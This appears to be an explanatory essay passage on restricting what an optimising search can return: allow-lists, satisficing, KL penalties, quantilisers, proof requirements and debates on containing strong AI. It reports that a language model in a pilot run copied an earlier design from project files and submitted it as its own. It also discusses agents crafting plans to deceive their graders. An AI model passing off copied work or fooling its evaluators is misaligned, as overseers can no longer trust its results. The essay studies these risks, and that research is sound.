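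This is better evidence of planning than the Leela experiments provide, because the network forms a plan for the whole level, revises it and acts on it. The claim that the network evaluates alternatives has the weakest support, since it is based mainly on individual examples. Sokoban may also be an unusually favourable case, because the network's layout matches the grid and the network uses the same weights in every round, which suits a short routine that improves the plan a little each time. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in another type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they say it is unknown whether networks in general learn to plan.

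### Plans without a known objective

Neither the Leela experiments nor the Sokoban ones identified an objective inside a network, and Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser only if it contains one. The Sokoban probes can show where the network will push a box, but not why it takes one route rather than another.

Suppose every training level ends as soon as the last box reaches its target. A network that aims to put boxes on targets and one that aims to end the level would then form the same plans, and the probes would give the same readings. Telling them apart would require a level where the aims conflict, such as one with an exit that ends the level while boxes are still out of place. Bush and colleagues did try unusual levels, including some with extra boxes or with walls that appeared or disappeared. These tested whether the network could still plan in a new layout, but they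 did not put possible aims in conflict.

Finding a number inside the network that looks like a score would not settle the question either. In Filan's badly written maze program, the variable called "my_utility" held a quantity that the program minimised. If a researcher found a number in the Sokoban network that rose whenever a box got closer to a target, they would still need to change it and see whether the network then chose a different plan. Even if the number did determine which plan the network selected, a later layer might discard that plan before the network made its move, as with Leela's forgotten puzzles.

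## Limiting what a search can return

The people who run a search can limit what it can return, even when nobody can fully explain the result. The simplest way is not to search at all and to write the program by hand. For example, a few lines of ordinary code can send a lift to the floor whose button someone has pressed. Writing a score for good lift behaviour and searching for a program that maximises it would add risk and save no work.

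Search is useful for the parts of a system that people can't write by hand, and these are often small. A delivery robot may need a trained network to build a three-dimensional map from its camera images, but an ordinary route-finding program can then choose the path. Engineers can also check the map against the real street. A single network that turned images directly into steering would give them nothing similar to check.

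### Narrowing the space

If a search is necessary, the next option is to remove harmful candidates before it starts. For example, a heating program that can only turn the boiler on or off can't light a fire in the living room, so it doesn't need a rule against doing so.

Such a restriction can be a *block-list*, which excludes candidates known to be bad, or an *allow-list*, which admits only those known to be acceptable. Suppose 1,000 of a million candidates are harmful, and a block-list catches 999 of them. If a fault in the score ranks the remaining one highest, argmax returns it every time despite the block-list. A search limited to an allow-list of 500 harmless candidates can't return it. But if the engineers picked those 500 without regard to score, there is only about a 1 in 2,000 chance that the best harmless candidate is among them.

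The developers of Kevin, the language model that writes programs for graphics chips, used a block-list of rules against the tricks they had found. They could hardly have listed every acceptable program. An allow-list can also cover a range of settings, such as every oven temperature from 180 to 230 degrees, but settings that are safe separately may be unsafe together. A circuit rated for 3 kilowatts can power either of two 2-kilowatt heaters, but not both at once. A sensible approach is to start with a narrow list and widen it as people check more combinations.

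One rule of thumb is that a search is safe if somebody understands its procedure, score and space well enough. Statisticians understand all three when they fit a line to points. But large recurrent networks can carry out almost any computation, so nobody can guarantee that every candidate in a space of them is safe.

The rule is too strict when every candidate is harmless, because nobody then needs to understand the score or the procedure. It can also be too lax, because harm depends on how people use the candidate the search returns. A fitted line is harmless on a graph, but a clinic that uses it to set doses could injure a patient whose weight is far outside the range of the data.

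### Selecting less strongly

If the search space must include some bad candidates, a weaker search is less likely to find them. *Satisficing*, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means accepting any candidate that is good enough. With a threshold of 75 points, a baker who tests the eight loaves in order stops after three tests, at loaf C, which scores one point less than loaf F.

How well a threshold protects against faults in the score depends on how high it is set. Suppose 1,000 of a million plans deserve a mark above 90, five of these deserve a mark above 99, and a fault in the score gives ten worthless plans a mark of 100. A random choice among the plans marked above 90 picks a worthless one about 1% of the time. With a threshold of 99, it picks a worthless one about 67% of the time. How the search finds acceptable plans also matters. If a powerful procedure proposes the worthless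 plans first, a satisficer accepts one immediately.

*Early stopping* limits how far a search goes instead of how good its result must be. In the content recommender example, where the score left out two of the four things that people cared about, utility peaked at 20 when the score reached 10. If the system divides its remaining resources equally between the two missing attributes, utility is still 19.5 at a score of 12 but falls to 16 at a score of 14. Stopping slightly late therefore reduces utility only a little. It is hard to know when to stop, however, because nobody can measure utility directly. The firm could survey its users every week and stop when their answers got worse, but this would work only if the system changed slowly between surveys.

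A *KL penalty* lets the search continue but penalises it for moving away from the baseline distribution. The search maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the baseline, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The optimal distribution multiplies each candidate's baseline probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Developers often use this penalty when they train a language model by reinforcement learning, with the original model as the baseline.

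Suppose ordinary answers score 0, and one answer in a million scores 100 because of a fault. With β = 10, that answer's probability rises by a factor of about 22,000, to roughly 2%. With β = 5, it rises to 99.8%. Capping the KL divergence directly has a similar weakness, because the divergence is an average over all candidates. A cap of 1 nat still allows the one-in-a-million answer a probability of about 9.5%. For the same reason, heavy-tailed errors can make a KL penalty ineffective.

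### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor's *quantiliser* avoids this by capping the probability of each candidate separately. Her example of the danger is a maximiser that must win money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. The example is in her paper's abstract, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) included in its announcement, *New paper* (2015).

A quantiliser needs a baseline distribution and a share q, such as 0.01. It ranks the candidates by score and keeps the best ones until their baseline probabilities add up to q. It then picks one of them at random, in proportion to those probabilities. If the last candidate kept would take the total above q, it gets only part of its usual weight. With eight equally likely loaves and q = 1/4, a quantiliser returns F or C with equal probability.

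The guarantee follows directly. Let b(x) be the baseline probability of candidate x. The quantiliser picks a candidate it has kept with probability b(x)/q, and never picks one it has discarded, so no candidate's probability exceeds b(x)/q. If c(x) is the harm that x does, and harm is never negative, then

expected harm = Σ p(x)c(x) ≤ Σ b(x)c(x)/q = (1/q) × expected harm under the baseline,

where p(x) is the probability that the quantiliser picks x. If the baseline causes a disaster once in a million decisions and q is 0.01, the quantiliser causes one at most once in 10,000. This holds even if the disastrous candidate has the highest score of all, in which case argmax would return it every time.

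A program can do this without ranking the whole space. It draws 10,000 candidates from the baseline and picks one at random from the best 100. On average, 0.01 of the 10,000 draws are disastrous, and each has at most a 1 in 100 chance of being picked, so the risk is again at most 1 in 10,000. Taking the best of 100 draws has the same guarantee, but the result beats 99.0% of the baseline on average, compared with 99.5% for the quantiliser. No method under the same cap gets a higher average score than the quantiliser, because it gives the best candidates as much probability as the cap allows.

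The guarantee's usefulness depends on the baseline. Confirming a one-in-a-million risk with 95% confidence takes about three million samples without a disaster. If the baseline is a network that imitates people, its mistakes add to the risk. If once in 10,000 decisions it does something disastrous that people would never do, the limit with q = 0.01 rises to 1 in 100. A baseline that treats all possible plans as equally likely is usually useless, because good plans are rare. If one random plan in a trillion works, q must be about a trillionth, so the guarantee limits the risk only to a trillion times the baseline's.

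The guarantee also applies only to a single decision. Over 10,000 independent decisions, the baseline in the example has a 1% chance of at least one disaster, while the quantiliser's chance can be as high as 63%. If the program quantilises each step of a ten-step plan separately, the cap on the whole plan becomes 100¹⁰ times its baseline probability. That cap is too high to rule anything out, so the program has to quantilise complete plans instead.

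A quantiliser's results score lower, on average, than those of a search that picks the best candidate. If scores follow a normal distribution, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 averages 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of a million candidates averages 4.9. When the baseline is human work, the quantiliser's output is about as good as the best 1% of human attempts. Developers who want better results will be tempted to lower q.

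One way to choose q is to measure the score's own errors. Error is never negative if we ignore its direction, so the same inequality applies to it. Suppose baseline scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and are wrong by half a point on average. The quantiliser's average score is 100 − 50q, and its average error is at most 0.5/q, so its true worth is at least

100 − 50q − 0.5/q.

The guarantee is highest at q = 0.1, where it equals 90. At q = 0.01 it falls to 49.5, the same as with no selection. The true worth may be much higher, but a developer who relied on the guarantee would have no reason to select so strongly.

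Critics have objected that a quantiliser is little more than a perfect optimiser with a restriction on how much it can output. Picking one of 100 random draws takes only log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, and researchers had already considered restricting an AI's output and found it unsatisfactory. The comparison is fair, but a quantiliser's safety comes from restricting it relative to a baseline that people have reason to trust. Another worry is that a quantiliser might write a program that maximises the score without any limit. If people in the baseline would write such a program once in a million times, the cap applies to writing it, as to any other action, but not to what the program does afterwards.

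### Requiring a proof

A stricter limit is to return only candidates with a proof that they meet some requirement. Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues (2026) searched for spacecraft controllers this way in *Proof-Carrying Evolution*. In their docking problem, the spacecraft starts just over a metre from its target and has to arrive without breaking a speed limit, which is 0.2 metres a second at the target and rises with distance.

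Each candidate consists of 24 numbers. Some determine how the controller sets the thrust from the spacecraft's position and velocity. The others define a *certificate*, a function V that resembles the height of a bowl. V is zero when the spacecraft is motionless at the target and positive in every other state. A checker confirms that the controller reduces V by at least a fixed factor at each one-second step. In one typical design, each step leaves at most 77.2% of the previous value. After 38 steps, V is below 1/18,000 of its starting value, which guarantees that the spacecraft is within 2 centimetres of the target and moving at no more than 2 centimetres a second.

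The checker also confirms that the region below some level of the bowl contains all the mission's starting points and lies entirely within the speed limit. Because V never rises, the spacecraft can't leave that region. This argument covers every approach that starts inside the region, not only those someone has simulated.

The checks use exact fractions and take milliseconds, so the search can run them on every candidate. In the main docking experiments, the score was the guaranteed docking time. Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, later confirmed the best design from each method.

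Waiting until the end to discard designs without valid certificates would have worked much less well. Jain and colleagues ran 20 searches that used random mutation to reduce a simulated cost and ignored the certificates. Of the 560 starting designs, 144 had valid certificates, but none of the 10,120 new designs did. When the team repeated the searches and reserved half the places among the surviving designs for certified ones, 515 new designs had valid certificates. The team also looked for new certificates for 9,399 controllers from the unrestricted searches and found only two.

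The uncertified controllers may have been safe, because a certificate of some other form might exist. Requiring proof excludes them anyway, but it also means that nobody has to trust whatever proposes the designs, which in some of the experiments was a language model.

The experiments give less support for using a language model. When GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed about one design in eight, the median guaranteed docking times were 38.5 and 38 seconds respectively, compared with 52 seconds for the best standard method. But a conventional optimiser that also adjusted the certificates reached 40 seconds, and the team detected no difference between it and either model. On a harder problem, turning a spacecraft to the right orientation, every search method's median result was worse than that of a hand-tuned controller.

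A proof requirement can't prevent a model from copying an earlier answer. In one pilot run, a language model with access to the project's files found a design from an earlier run and submitted it as its own. The checker was right to accept the design, but the result didn't show how well the model could search. When Jain and colleagues hid the files, the same starting point led to a result 2.6 times worse. Limits on what a search returns don't restrict how it finds the result, so they isolated the later runs.

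Adam Chlipala's *Formal Verification: The Ultimate Fitness Function* (2026) argues more broadly for combining search with proof. Chlipala helped build Fiat Cryptography, a tool used by all the major web browsers that generates cryptographic code together with a proof that it computes the right function. Experts could still write faster code by hand, so he and his collaborators built CryptOpt, which makes small changes to a program, such as reordering its instructions, and keeps the fastest version. A checker then proves that this version computes the same function as the original. The checker has itself been proved correct, so it won't accept a wrong program even if the search makes a mistake.

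CryptOpt can leave the proof until the end because its changes should never alter what the program computes. The random changes in the docking search lacked this property, so that search had to use the certificates to guide selection throughout.

Chlipala argues that proof is an unusually good test for evolutionary search. In natural selection, testing an animal may take its whole lifetime. A proof can cover every case, while ordinary software tests cover only the cases that someone tries. A sceptical outsider can also check a proof quickly, even if it was hard to find. A search could therefore use wild suggestions from a language model and accept only those that come with a valid proof.

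### What the specification leaves out

A proof establishes only the property somebody wrote down. Chlipala warns that proving the wrong property may leave people worse off, because it gives them a false sense of security. CryptOpt has an unusually complete specification, since the original program defines the right answer for every input. But a proof that two programs give the same answers doesn't show that they take the same time, and in cryptography the time a calculation takes can reveal a secret key.

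Outside such narrow tasks, the specification may be harder to write than the program. *How Does Formal Verification Affect Software Testing?* contrasts the requirement that a program never use an empty memory reference with the requirement that a robot never injure a human. According to the post, researchers know extremely little about how to verify the second kind.

The spacecraft study shows how a search's results can depend on a simplification in the specification. In another of its problems, a spacecraft pursues a target that can also fire its thrusters, and the score is how close the pursuer is guaranteed to get. The model assumed that thrust changes a spacecraft's velocity at each step but doesn't affect its position until the next one, whereas real thrust also moves the spacecraft during the step. Jain and colleagues corrected this and rechecked 12 designs. For the six that had guaranteed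 the closest approach, the guaranteed distance grew by a factor of between 2.9 and 4.7. For the other six it grew by at most 1.55, and the first six no longer ranked highest. Every original proof was correct, but the best scores had depended on the simplified model.

The software that checks proofs can also have faults. An early version of the project's audit accepted a forged report for a proof of a false statement, so the team had to replace that version.

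### Whether limits can contain a strong search

AI safety researchers disagree about how much these limits would help with a system that can make plans for the world at large. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (also published as *Omni Test*), Yudkowsky argues that an AI's code has a bug if it would do serious harm were the AI suddenly to know every fact and be able to bring about any outcome it chose. This holds however unlikely the AI is to gain such power. NASA would not keep software that blew up a rocket whenever four planets lined up, even if no such alignment was due for a century.

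A block-list fails this test because a more powerful AI would have new options that nobody thought to exclude. With an allow-list, the AI would leave those options alone until its users approved them, so this approach can pass. A plan in which programmers watch for sudden gains in ability and press a pause button can also fail, because the gains might come too fast for them to react. Yudkowsky would instead have the AI detect the gains and pause itself. He still recommends physical barriers, such as a room shielded against radio signals, but only as a backup.

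He concedes that perhaps no design could use unlimited power safely, and asks only that a system notice when it gains such power and suspend itself. Even this is hard to verify, because nobody can put a program in the situation the test describes. The test is most useful for finding designs whose safety depends on a guess about what the system can't do.

In Conjecture's *Abstracting The Hardness of Alignment* (2022), Adam Shimi discusses when optimisation becomes dangerous and coins the term *unbounded atomic optimisation*. By "optimisation" he means pushing the physical world towards some set of states, and he explicitly doesn't mean a search algorithm. It is "unbounded" if nobody knows its limit, and "atomic" if nobody can in practice interrupt it before it finishes. That could be because computers are fast, because nobody understands what the system is doing, or because too many people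 would have to agree to stop it.

Shimi argues that modest targets don't remove the danger. His example is a target of 20 billion paperclips a year in the United States, about twice the current number. Many harmless states of the world meet this target. But if the system must also make it nearly certain that the target is met and continues to be met, it will put any extra effort into securing the result, perhaps by reorganising the world around paperclip production. This is a problem for satisficing, because a threshold on the number of paperclips doesn't limit the effort spent on making sure the threshold is met.

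A search for a delivery route has a known budget and an off switch, so it has neither of Shimi's two properties. His argument therefore doesn't count against automated search in general. It does suggest that a good limit has a known maximum and a way to stop the search. A quantiliser provides a maximum of a sort, but only for each decision.

Alex Turner and Garrett Baker go further and argue against building agents that aim for a high mark from a grader. They object to the agent having that motive, not to the use of scores in training. In their analogy, one child is taught to work hard, and another is taught to do whatever a parent will judge to be hard work. The two behave alike at first, but as the second child gets cleverer, it finds ways to be judged hard-working without doing the work.

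They expect the same from an AI that searches for the plan a grader rates highest, even if the grader is very good. Suppose the grader is a group of enhanced humans who think about each plan for 5,000 years. Among all possible plans, there is probably one that would damage the group's judgement and make them give the plan an enormous rating, and a complete search would find it.

One reply is that the grader can be improved as the agent improves, because judging a plan is easier than inventing one. Turner and Baker answer that this stops being true when the inventor knows how the judge works and designs plans to deceive it. A second reply is to quantilise. Turner and Baker ask what the baseline and the share q would be, and whether any choice would produce mostly good plans. Defenders answer that the baseline can be human behaviour, and that q can be set from measured errors in the grader.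 This is reasonable for tasks that people already do fairly well, but offers little for plans far beyond anything in the baseline.

A third reply is that any agent that chooses between plans has to evaluate them, and its evaluations will contain errors. Turner and Baker accept this, but say that the size of the problem depends on how hard the agent searches. For example, someone who compares three research projects while in a bad mood may pick the wrong one, but is unlikely to come to serious harm. People still disagree about whether an AI could do very difficult work while considering only a modest number of sensible plans.

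Turner and Baker say that a strong enough agent would exploit even a grader for noughts and crosses if it could use any plan in the real world. But if a program can only name one of nine squares, its grader can follow the rules of the game exactly, and none of the program's possible outputs could deceive anyone.

### Choosing limits for a heating controller

Suppose a manager wants a program to choose the overnight temperature for an office. People work there for ten hours a day at 20 °C, and the average winter temperature outside is 4 °C. Heat use, in degree-hours, is the gap between the inside and outside temperatures multiplied by the hours it lasts. The working day uses 10 × 16 = 160, and a night setting of T degrees adds 14 × (T − 4). The score is the negative of this total.

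The score leaves out a water pipe in an outside wall. The pipe's temperature is 0.6 times the inside temperature, T, plus 0.4 times the outside temperature, so it freezes when the outside temperature falls below −1.5 × T. If the heating is off, it freezes in any frost. The coldest night on record was −15 °C, and one night in 1,000 is colder than −13.5 °C.

The manager takes the baseline from records of caretakers who used each whole-degree setting from 9 to 18 °C equally often. Only the 9 °C setting could have frozen the pipe, so the baseline risk is one night in 10,000. The KL penalty and the quantiliser each produce a new setting every night.

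| Limit | Night setting | Heat per day | Risk to the pipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Off | 160 | Freezes in any frost |
| Allow-list of 8 to 16 °C | 8 °C | 216 | Freezes below −12 °C |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.2 | 9 or 10 °C | 237 on average | Freezes on 1 night in 2,000 |
| KL penalty, β = 14 | Mostly 9 °C | 238 on average | Freezes on about 1 night in 1,600 |
| Satisficing: count down from 16 °C and stop below 260 | 11 °C | 258 | Freezes below −16.5 °C |
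| Proof that the pipe stays above 1 °C at −15 °C outside | 12 °C | 272 | Freezes below −18 °C |
| No search: a fixed 16 °C | 16 °C | 328 | Freezes below −24 °C |

The allow-list excludes switching the heating off, but whoever wrote it did not consider a night at −15 °C. Satisficing works only because the program starts at the warm end. If it started with the heating off, it would accept that immediately. The quantiliser excludes the eight warmest of the caretakers' settings and everything they never tried. Its risk is five times the baseline's, the maximum the guarantee allows. With 150 nights each winter, this means about one frozen pipe every 13 years.

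Suppose a degree-hour costs 10 pence and a burst pipe costs £20,000. The proof requirement uses 35 more degree-hours a day than the quantiliser, which adds £525 to the heating bill each winter. The quantiliser's risk of a burst pipe costs an average of £1,500 a winter, so the manager should choose the proof requirement. The 12 °C setting saves £840 a winter compared with a fixed 16 °C.

The manager has only one temperature to choose, so they can solve 0.6T − 6 > 1 instead of running a search. A search would be more useful in an office with 30 rooms that can each start warming up at a different time. The manager could fix 12 °C as the minimum in every room and let the search choose the starting times. The proof would still not cover a boiler breakdown or damp, so the manager would also need an alarm on the boiler and a humidity sensor in the coldest room.
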